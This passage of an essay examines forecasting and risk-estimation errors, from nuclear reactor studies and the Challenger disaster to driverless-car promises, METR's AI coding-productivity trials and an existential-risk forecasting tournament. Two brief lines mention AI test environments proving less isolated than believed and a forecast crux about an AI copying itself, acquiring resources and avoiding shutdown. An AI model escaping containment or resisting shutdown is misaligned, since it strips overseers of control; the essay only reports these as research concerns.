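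Other errors made reactors look too dangerous. The study gave almost no credit to operators who improvise during an accident, as they had at Browns Ferry, and it often used the cautious assumptions that regulators prefer. Rasmussen's team had claimed that its results were uncertain by a factor of five, which for a meltdown means a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000. Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that this range was too narrow. Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen agreed.

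Even an industry-side rebuttal, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, accepted this criticism. It concluded that the study had most likely overestimated the risk by a factor of 12, and that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. The experts disagreed by much more than a factor of five. In 1982, another report from the same firm concluded that the study had underestimated the risk, and an industry institute replied that the firm's new figures were 30 times too high.

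Rasmussen's team was overprecise, which looks like the finance chiefs' error, but it is hard to say that the team leaned towards complacency. The publicity for its study clearly leaned that way. According to the policy statement that Hendrie (1979), the NRC's chairman, sent to Congress, the press release said that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. Lewis told the NRC that the study's Executive Summary was a public statement that reactors were safe, not a summary. In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the Executive Summary and said it did not regard the overall risk estimate as reliable.

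### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

Ten weeks later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. WASH-1400 had used fault trees to correctly identify small leaks and human error as important causes of accidents, even if its overall odds were unreliable. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was paying too little attention to both causes.

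A reactor exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, and three cores melted at Fukushima in 2011. Power reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years in total, so if each reactor had a 1 in 20,000 chance of a meltdown a year, we would expect about one. Leaving out smaller fuel melts at some early reactors, there have been three major accidents, or five if each Fukushima core counts separately. If the expected number is one, the chance of three or more is about 8%, and the chance of five or more is about 0.4%. The 0.4% figure assumes that meltdowns are independent, but the same tsunami caused all three at Fukushima.

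The comparison is also a little unfair to Rasmussen's team, which had studied two American reactors and extended the results to about 100, because Chernobyl was a very different Soviet design. The United States has had one core meltdown at a reactor of the type the team studied, in more than 4,000 reactor-years. If the odds were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one meltdown in that time was about one in five. The estimate seems to have been too low, perhaps by a factor of three to five, but the record does not rule out the original figure for American reactors.

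The study's treatment of tsunamis was a clearer mistake. It treated the risk as negligible because coastal plants had to withstand the largest waves anyone expected. At Fukushima, the wave was higher than the plant's designers had allowed for and flooded the backup generators. An analysis that assumes a safeguard will work cannot estimate the risk that it will fail. AI developers had a similar surprise in 2026, when test environments they had thought were isolated turned out not to be.

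The method itself survived. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now describes this kind of risk assessment as a major part of how it regulates reactors.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

On 28 January 1986, the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of its booster rockets. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. By the managers' estimate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

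People also disagreed about the risk that the main engines, which worked perfectly on *Challenger*'s last flight, would cause a mission to fail:

| Source of the estimate | Chance per flight |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

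These estimates can't all be reasonable readings of the same evidence. By Feynman's own rough calculation, unknown problems alone gave each engine about a 1 in 500 chance of failing per mission.

The shuttle's boosters were solid-fuel rockets, and a safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of such rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for a mature design, and that great care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no people. Because the shuttle did, they wrote, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Carrying astronauts may lead people to build a rocket more carefully, but it is not evidence that the rocket is safe.

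NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, *Challenger* and then *Columbia* in 2003. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been about 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been less than one in a million. The forecasts differed by a factor of 1,000, so two accidents are enough to tell which was closer, although that is usually too few to judge a forecaster by.

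Even the engineers may have been too optimistic about the early flights. In 2011, NASA's safety analysts estimated in retrospect that each of the first nine flights had about a 1 in 9 chance of disaster, and each of the next 16 about 1 in 10. If so, the chance of getting through all 25 without a loss was only about 6%, and *Challenger* was lost on the 25th.

### When success looks like safety

The 24 safe flights before the accident were weak evidence for the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. Such a run was almost certain if that figure was right, but it also had a 79% chance of happening if the true risk was 1 in 100. By Bayes' rule, the run should have multiplied the odds favoring the managers' figure over 1 in 100 by only about 1.3.

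There had also been warning signs on those flights. Hot gas had eroded some of the O-rings, in one case to a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test. Officials called this a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared it to a bridge in which a beam that should not have cracked at all has cracked a third of the way through. The bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. Nobody understood why the erosion was worse on some flights than others, so nobody could be confident that it would stop at a third.

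Engine inspectors relaxed their standards in a similar way. Aviation regulators counted any crack in a turbine blade as a failure, but NASA eventually counted a blade as failed only if it broke completely, and by that definition none had failed.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalisation of deviance" in her 1996 book on the *Challenger* launch. Each time a shuttle returned safely despite a problem, engineers and managers came to accept the problem and used it as the standard for judging the next one. Vaughan argued that they mostly followed NASA's rules and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. The same pattern preceded the *Columbia* accident. Insulating foam had fallen off the fuel tank on many flights without causing a disaster, and managers came to treat it as a maintenance problem until a piece made a hole in *Columbia*'s wing.

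Normalisation does not fully explain the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. Many of the engineers who put the risk at 1 in 100 kept working on the shuttle, so people can get used to a danger without thinking it is small. Feynman suggested that managers may have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to keep their government funding, or may have believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. If they exaggerated deliberately, the figure reflects NASA's need for funding and is not evidence of how people judge risk.

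NASA did better with the shuttle's flight software, and Feynman praised the people who checked it. A separate group looked for faults as if it were a customer and took every error it found very seriously. Managers had recently suggested cutting back these tests because they were expensive and the software had such a good record.

### The illusion of control

Some psychologists would add that people overestimate their power over events. In a 1975 paper, Ellen Langer described an office lottery in which some people chose their ticket and others were handed one. Every ticket had the same chance of winning. People who had chosen their ticket wanted $8.67 on average to sell it, and the others wanted $1.96. Langer called this the "illusion of control".

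The finding has not held up well. In 2021, Joowon Klusowski, Deborah Small and Joseph Simmons reported 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, in which choosing between equivalent options rarely made people feel more likely to win. When it did, this was apparently because some participants already believed the options were different. People may also want more money for a ticket they picked because they like it.

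The illusion of control is a doubtful explanation for the shuttle managers' confidence, because inspections and repairs do make a rocket safer, whereas nobody can improve a lottery ticket. The managers overestimated how much safer. They may also have been unrealistically optimistic, expecting misfortune to strike other people's projects rather than their own, but we can't separate the effect of this optimism from that of the pressure they were under using Feynman's evidence.

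### Allowing for a flawed analysis

Someone who reads that a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance should also ask how likely the calculation is to be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk analysis gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that the analysis is sound. Either it is sound or it is flawed, so the full probability is

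risk = P(sound) × risk if sound + P(flawed) × risk if flawed.

Suppose an analysis puts the risk of disaster at 1 in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis has a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. In 100 million such cases, there would be 99 disasters among the 99 million with a sound analysis and 1,000 among the 1 million with a flawed one. The overall risk is therefore about 1 in 91,000, eleven times the stated risk, and more than 90% of the disasters happen where the analysis was flawed.

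A 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Longer calculations have more places for errors. A safety analysis for a particle collider in New York had about 30 steps and put the risk of turning the Earth into "strange matter" below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

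That collider's safety case did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural particle collisions had not already destroyed the Earth, but if they had, nobody would be here to notice. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk, below 1 in a trillion per year, was lower than the original figure, so finding a flaw does not always mean that the danger is greater.

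The main objection to the formula is that the risk if the analysis is flawed is itself a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. With the same stated risk of 1 in a million and the same 1% chance of a flaw, the results are:

| Risk if flawed | Corrected risk | Compared with stated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 917,000 | 1.09 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 91,000 | 11 times |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,001 times |

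Readers can therefore find support for alarm or reassurance by choosing the last row or the first. Ord and colleagues admit that this number is the hardest to estimate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) correctly replies that risk managers always have to work with rough and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice, but that doesn't help them choose a row.

If NASA's managers had given their analysis a 90% chance of being sound, and used the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 for the case where it was flawed, they would have put the risk at about 1 in 1,000, or 100 times their official figure. The record of earlier rockets supported the engineers' estimate, but nobody has a comparable record for a particle collider. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below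 10⁻⁴⁰. When the calculated risk is that small, practically all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the physics is wrong, and the calculation doesn't measure that risk.

A second, independent argument that a system is safe provides more assurance than adding a decimal place to the estimated odds of an accident. If each of two arguments has a 1% chance of being flawed and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. But if the arguments share an assumption, a mistake in that assumption can undermine both.

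The correction hardly matters for moderate probabilities. It also lowers probabilities very close to 100%. Suppose an argument implies a 99.99% chance of catastrophe, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed. If the risk would be only 5% in that case, the overall probability of catastrophe falls to about 90%.

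## Promised dates for driverless cars and promised savings from AI coding tools

During the 2010s, executives at carmakers and technology companies repeatedly promised driverless cars within about five years, and they were badly wrong. But like NASA's managers, they stood to gain from sounding sure, so their record alone can't show what they believed. Software developers who forecast how much time AI would save them had much less to gain, and they were also too optimistic.

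### The promises and the cars

MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car* pointed out that driverless cars were repeatedly said to be five years away. Most of the promises below come from that article. Nissan's comes from IEEE Spectrum's *Nissan Says*, and Elon Musk's second promise comes from CBS News' *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year*.

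| Made in | Who | Promise | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Self-driving cars for everyone | 2017 |
| 2013 | Carlos Ghosn, Nissan | Cars with "Autonomous Drive" | 2020 |
| 2014 | Elon Musk, Tesla | Much the same as Brin's | 2019 |
| 2015 | Google | A finished autonomous car | 2020 |
| 2016 | Ford | A commercial fleet with no steering wheels or pedals | 2021 |
| 2016 | BMW | An entirely autonomous car on the road | 2021 |
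| 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | More than a million robotaxis | 2020 |

Some of these promises were vaguer than they look. Ghosn later told reporters that he expected "autonomous" cars in cities in 2020 but cars with no driver probably in 2025, according to VentureBeat. In 2019 Musk promised the million robotaxis "next year for sure" but said regulators would not approve them everywhere, according to Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day*. He also said that every new Tesla already had the necessary hardware and needed only a software update, so the million he promised were largely ordinary Teslas.

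The roboticist Rodney Brooks collected 23 predictions about driverless cars by industry leaders in 2017. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) counted 17 that had come due by the end of 2021, and none had come true or was close. He and the investor Kai-Fu Lee had correctly predicted that no autonomous Tesla taxis would be on the road at the end of 2020. Brooks took the 23 predictions from a website that could not include companies that never named a date, so his list probably makes the industry look more optimistic than it was.

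Driverless taxis arrived several years late. By October 2026, Waymo, which began as a Google project, was operating in 15 US cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). It had more than 4,000 vehicles and was giving over 500,000 paid rides a week (Formosa Deportiva, 2026, *Teslas Cybercab had a rocky first month in Austin*). It is less clear that the business is profitable. The division of Alphabet that includes Waymo and several other companies lost $2.05 billion that quarter on revenue of $372 million. In California, Waymo's cars had no passenger for nearly half of their miles (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

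Tesla was further behind, with only about 20 cars carrying passengers without a human supervisor in June 2026, according to 刘 (2026) in *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！*. Musk had aimed for a fleet of 500 by the end of 2025. By early December 2026, the fleet had grown to more than 1,300 robotaxis, according to an outside tracker cited by Kothari in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. That is about one for every 770 that Musk had promised for 2020.

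Brooks, the best-known sceptic, made mistakes too. In 2018, he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo seems to have beaten that date by years. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) uses the label "hemming and hawing" for technologies that seem to have arrived early but still depend on people behind the scenes. He has a point, though this sounds like one of the excuses that Tetlock's political experts made. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars blocked junctions while they waited for staff to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. Brooks's claim that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service" is harder to defend. By November, Tesla had more vehicles than Waymo on Texas's register of driverless vehicles, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s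 Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), though not every registered car was carrying passengers.

### The planning fallacy

Kahneman and Tversky called people's tendency to underestimate how long a project will take, even when they know that similar projects have run late, the "planning fallacy". Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross published the classic experiments in 1994. In one, 37 psychology students predicted when they would finish their honours theses. On average, they expected to need 33.9 days, or 48.6 days if everything went as badly as possible. They took 55.5 days, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted.

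Buehler and his colleagues also asked people to think aloud while they made a prediction. Most described how they would do the work and hardly mentioned how long such work had taken them before. When they thought about past delays, they tended to blame one-off events, such as a broken computer. The bias disappeared when the researchers had people recall how long similar tasks had taken and work out how the new task might go the same way. People who predicted when someone else would finish did not share the bias, and if anything were too pessimistic.

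This explains much of the delay in driverless cars. An engineer can list the steps needed to make a car stop at red lights and give way to pedestrians, but no one can list every strange thing that happens on a road. Brooks blames years of delay on this "long tail of difficult situations". Leaving those situations out of a plan makes the predicted date too early, just as missing branches in a fault tree make the estimated risk too low.

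The usual remedy is to ignore the details of the plan and look at how similar projects turned out. For the students, that would have meant multiplying their estimates by about 1.6. It would have been harder for Ford and BMW, because none of the earlier five-year promises in the table had come due when they made theirs in 2016. They could have looked back to the 1939 World's Fair, where General Motors promised autonomous vehicles for 1960, but a forecaster could reasonably have thought that modern computers made that example irrelevant. Musk had less excuse in 2019, because Brin's deadline had passed and an earlier deadline of Musk's own was about to pass.

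### Honest optimism or sales talk

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large building projects, has collected the best-known data on overruns. In 2002, he and two colleagues compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels. Almost nine in ten cost more than planned, and the average overrun was 28% (45% for rail). His later database covers about 16,000 projects of many kinds, and only 8.5% met both their budget and their deadline.

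Flyvbjerg and his colleagues concluded in 2002 that planners were lying. They argued that honest mistakes should produce underruns about as often as overruns, and that planners should learn from them, but overruns had not shrunk in 70 years. Neither argument rules out an honest bias. The thesis students' errors also ran mostly in one direction, and people who blame every delay on a one-off event learn little from those delays, even if they aren't trying to deceive anyone.

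The transport researcher Martin Wachs got more direct evidence by interviewing planners and consultants in the 1980s. Some told him they had reworked their forecasts until the numbers suited their bosses. Flyvbjerg later argued that optimism and deception both play a part, and that deception matters more when political pressure is strong.

Overruns can also appear when nobody is biased or dishonest. Suppose two possible railways would each cost $100 million, and an honest but imprecise estimate for each is equally likely to be $80 million or $120 million. The government builds whichever looks cheaper. Three times out of four, at least one estimate will be $80 million, so the average estimate for the railway it builds is $90 million, and the average overrun is $10 million. Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau made this argument in 2013. Other critics object that Flyvbjerg measures overruns from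 the decision to build, before engineers have settled the design, so his figures include the cost of later changes to the project.

The same selection affects technology forecasts. If 20 companies make honest guesses about when driverless cars will arrive, the ones with the earliest dates will attract the most investors and journalists.

An executive's promise is therefore poor evidence of what he believes. A bold date can attract money and engineers, and missing it may do him little harm. Suppose 90% of executives who expect to meet a date would announce it, and so would 60% of those who privately doubt it. If we initially thought an executive was equally likely to be in either group, his announcement should raise the probability that he expects to meet the date only from 50% to 60%.

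Companies' investments are better evidence of what they expect. General Motors bought the driverless-car company Cruise for as much as $1 billion, and Ford invested $75 million in a maker of laser sensors, so they presumably thought driverless cars had some chance of arriving soon. But a 20% chance can justify a large investment if the potential return is big enough. General Motors suspended Cruise's service in 2023 and closed the company the following year. Fortune (2019) reports that Tesla's shares fell by 3.9% around the event where Musk promised a million robotaxis, and interprets the fall as a sign that investors doubted him.

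Sales talk can't explain every early date. Anthony Foxx, the US transport secretary, wasn't selling cars when he predicted in 2016 that fully autonomous cars would be everywhere by 2021 (The NESS, *Where's My Self-Driving Car?*, 2021). He may have trusted the people who were selling them.

### Do people believe what they want to believe?

Desirability bias, or wishful thinking, is the tendency to judge an outcome more likely because one wants it. Unrealistic optimism is the tendency to expect better luck than the facts justify, and psychologists often test it by asking people to compare themselves with others. In a 1980 study by Neil Weinstein, 258 students compared their chances of 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought they were 44% more likely than their classmates to own a home and 38% less likely to have a heart attack before 40. They can't all have been right,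 because the members of a group can't, on average, have better chances than the group's average.

However, some of this optimism may be a statistical artefact, as Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011. Suppose five people in a group of 100 will get a disease, and everyone knows who they are. The other 95 can truthfully say their risk is below average. On a scale from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely), they might answer −1, while the five answer +3. The average answer is −0.8, which looks like optimism even though everybody is right. It is misleading because the scale stops at +3, although the five people's risk is 20 times the group's average risk.

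This problem is worst for rare misfortunes, and Weinstein and other researchers used many of them. It should also make people look pessimistic about rare good events, since most people can truthfully say they are unlikely to win a big prize, and some later studies found that. Comparing forecasts with what happened avoids the problem, so the scale doesn't explain the finding that students finished their theses three weeks late.

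Weinstein's study also can't show that wanting an outcome makes people expect it. To test that, an experimenter has to vary how much people want the outcome and hold everything else constant. Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl reviewed such experiments in a 2007 meta-analysis. They found a clear effect in one kind of task, guessing whether the next card from a deck will be a marked one that wins or loses money, but little evidence of any effect when people gave probabilities instead. People who have to answer yes or no to a toss-up may well say what they hope will happen without believing it is more likely.

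Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found stronger evidence in later research on American football fans. They offered people up to $50 for correctly predicting the winner of a game, and fans still picked their own team too often. This suggests that the fans believed their predictions, because a wrong one would lose them the prize. But fans also hear and think more about their own team, so wanting it to win may not be the only reason they expect it to.

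Wishful thinking may also distort predictions by making people focus on their plans. In a 1997 study by Buehler and two colleagues, people with a financial reason to finish a task early predicted earlier completion dates, and they paid more attention to their plans and less to their past experience. An executive whose company depends on a launch date could make the same mistake through motivated reasoning, without lying.

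### The developers who thought they were faster

METR, the research non-profit that measures AI's time horizon, ran an experiment in which people had little reason to exaggerate (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 experienced software developers and paid them $150 an hour to do 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, on large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The tasks took about two hours each on average.

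The developers first forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. Then a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

The developers forecast that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed the reduction had been 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

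The 19% figure is an average with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%, so the size of the slowdown is very uncertain. The figure is also adjusted statistically because, by chance, the tasks that allowed AI were slightly harder. The raw difference was 34%. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown when they calculated the effect in several other ways. The developers timed themselves, though most also recorded their screens.

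These recordings suggest that with AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues thought the developers' knowledge of their own projects also contributed to the slowdown, because it left the AI with less to add.

The developers were good at judging which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they used AI and 0.59 when they didn't (1 would be perfect). But they misjudged how AI would affect their speed. The ordinary planning fallacy doesn't explain this mistake, because a developer who underestimates every task by a third will still get the difference AI makes about right. It also can't explain what they believed after finishing the work. They did each task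 only once, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time seem shorter.

Outside experts' forecasts were even further off. Becker and colleagues described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists and paid them more for accurate forecasts. The economists predicted that AI would reduce the time by 39%, and the specialists predicted 38%. This similarity suggests that wanting AI to succeed did not cause the error, since it should have made the specialists, who build AI, more optimistic than the economists.

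The experts may have been relying on earlier experiments. One had found that programmers were 56% faster with AI on a simple exercise. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes another, in which 96 Google engineers did a more realistic task and those with AI were about 21% faster. The experts' forecasts fall halfway between these results. That could be a coincidence, but research on planning does recommend using past results. However, the Google engineers were working on unfamiliar code, while METR's developers knew theirs extremely well, and a base rate from the wrong kind of case can mislead people as badly as having none.

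### What changed by 2026

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, using newer AI tools, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported the results in February. The figures are changes in how long developers took when they could use AI, so a minus sign means they were faster.

| | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
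| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, so both results are consistent with AI making no difference. But METR thinks the real savings were probably larger, because some developers refused to take part rather than do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

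This can hide most of the benefit. Suppose AI saves 60% of the time on three tasks in ten and 5% on the other seven, and all ten would take equally long without it. The total saving is 21.5%, but if developers keep the first three tasks out of the experiment, it will find only 5%.

The first trial is therefore good evidence that people misjudged the AI tools of early 2025, but it does not show that developers who say AI speeds them up today are wrong. If the 18% figure for the returning developers is about right, the original forecast of 24% was fairly close for the tools that came out later that year, and the developers, like the carmakers, may have been wrong mainly about timing.

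### Amara's law

Amara's law is that people expect too much of a new technology in the short run and too little in the long run. People usually credit it to Roy Amara, who led the Institute for the Future, a research group in California, but it isn't clear when he first said it. The computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider had already quoted a similar "modern maxim" in a 1965 book, that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten.

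One possible explanation is that people expect steady progress, while new technologies tend to follow an S-curve. Suppose the share of taxi rides in driverless cars t years after the first promise is 100/(1 + e^(−0.4(t − 15))) per cent, and a forecaster expects it to rise by three percentage points a year.

| Year | S-curve | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 15% |
| 10 | 12% | 30% |
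| 15 | 50% | 45% |
| 20 | 88% | 60% |
| 25 | 98% | 75% |

She is much too optimistic for the first ten years and much too pessimistic after 20, as the law says, but this depends on the slope she chooses. A forecaster who expected six points a year would be too optimistic throughout. One who waited until year 5 and extended the slow progress she saw then would expect only about 5% in year 10, and would be too pessimistic from the start. Exponential growth bias can explain why people underestimate progress in the later years, but the first guess must be too high for some other reason, such as the planning fallacy or a salesman's exaggerated claims.

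Nobody seems to have tested Amara's law directly. A test would need numerical forecasts from the same people of a technology's effects both a few years and a few decades ahead, and Muehlhauser found that old long-range forecasts are often too vague to score. People also tend to quote the law about technologies that eventually succeeded. Brooks mentions a forecast that flying taxis would bring in $1.5 billion worldwide in 2025. The actual revenue was zero, but a believer in the law can always reply that the long run has not arrived yet.

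Driverless cars clearly fit the first half of the law. Brooks's 2032 date doesn't support the second half, because the law is about people who make both mistakes, and Brooks was arguing against the optimists.

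## The 2022 tournament on risks to humanity

A forecast of human extinction by 2100 is harder to score than a carmaker's forecast of its launch date, because the deadline is decades away and nobody would be left to score the forecast if humanity did die out. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock runs with the economist Ezra Karger and Josh Rosenberg, still set out to collect careful forecasts of such risks. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022.

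There were 169 participants. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, counts 89 superforecasters, who had records of accuracy in earlier tournaments, and 80 domain experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. (Another post from the Forecasting Research Institute reverses the two numbers.)

### Four stages and two kinds of prize

Karger described the four stages in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and in the fourth, each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage and had to explain them. They wrote more than five million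 words of explanation.

A prize for accurate forecasts about 2100 would have motivated few people in 2022, so the organisers paid cash to participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. They also tested bonuses for predicting other participants' forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had proposed this method because it gives people feedback within days. If participants cannot agree on an answer in advance, the best way to predict what careful forecasters will say is usually to think carefully about the question oneself.

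The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. Their success shows that they understood the other participants, but it is weaker evidence that they could predict the future, because scoring people this way can't detect a mistake that everyone shares.

The median forecasts for 2100 were:

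| | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | about 0.004% |
| A tenth of humanity dying within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| The same, caused by AI | 12% | 2% |

The AI and nuclear rows give the views of experts on those subjects, and there were only about ten nuclear experts.

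The experts and superforecasters agreed about the risk from natural causes, for which scientists have a long record of events such as asteroid impacts. So the experts weren't simply exaggerating every small probability. They also agreed fairly well with the superforecasters about what AI would be able to do. The experts expected an advanced AI system, defined in the question by a long list of abilities, in 2046, and the superforecasters in 2060. The two groups disagreed more about the consequences. Experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

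Neither the experts nor the superforecasters were a random sample. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. But Karger thought the most worried experts might not have joined because they were too busy trying to reduce the risks. Three superforecasters told him they would not take part because they didn't think the risks were serious. These selection effects work in different directions, and nobody has measured how large they are.

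The definition of extinction may also have misled forecasters. In a comment on Morris's post, Vasco Grilo pointed out that the question required the population to fall to 5,000, a loss of 99.99994%. He guessed that many forecasters were instead estimating the chance of losing 99% to 99.99%, which would leave at least 800,000 people alive.

### Four months of argument

The experts and superforecasters hardly persuaded each other. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger was reluctant to attribute even this change to persuasion, because the public was starting to pay more attention to AI safety at the time.

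Which gap matters depends on how someone uses the forecasts. A cost-benefit analysis that multiplies the probability by the harm will give an answer eight times as large with the experts' forecasts as with the superforecasters'. The economist Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for future biological catastrophes, and Karger noted that many of Clancy's results depend on which group's forecasts he uses.

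Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this lack of movement would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing clues about the distant future. They find it less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, since it would be decades before anyone could embarrass them by proving them wrong. As support, the researchers report that the people most convinced of AI's dangers gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

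The second finding suggests a bias. The first is harder to interpret, because someone who correctly believed that AI would not become dangerous until the 2040s would also give unremarkable forecasts for 2024.

Participants blamed the format too. They argued in written comments with mostly anonymous teammates, and one said replies usually took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the subject. Some arguments were also poor. Karger remembered experts citing the philosopher Toby Ord's published estimates of these risks, and superforecasters replying that this was only one philosopher's opinion. A commenter on the institute's announcement reported that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out.

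### Twenty-two people who disagreed more

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up in April and May 2023 that dealt with several of these complaints. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about it. The project lasted eight weeks and included video calls and moderators. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant spent 31. In its summary of *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute reports that each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

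The sceptics' median forecast for an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six members of the worried group lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to the attention policymakers and the public had given AI after the release of GPT-4.

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and change their forecasts for 2100. A forecaster can expect such a question to move her only by a limited amount, because her present forecast must equal the average of the forecasts she would make after each answer, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. The institute gives the example of a worried participant whose forecast is 25% and who thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her forecast will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will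 rise to 29.7%, which gives an average of 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. This counted as a good crux, even though by her own estimate it had an 80% chance of moving her further from the sceptics.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of participants by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%.

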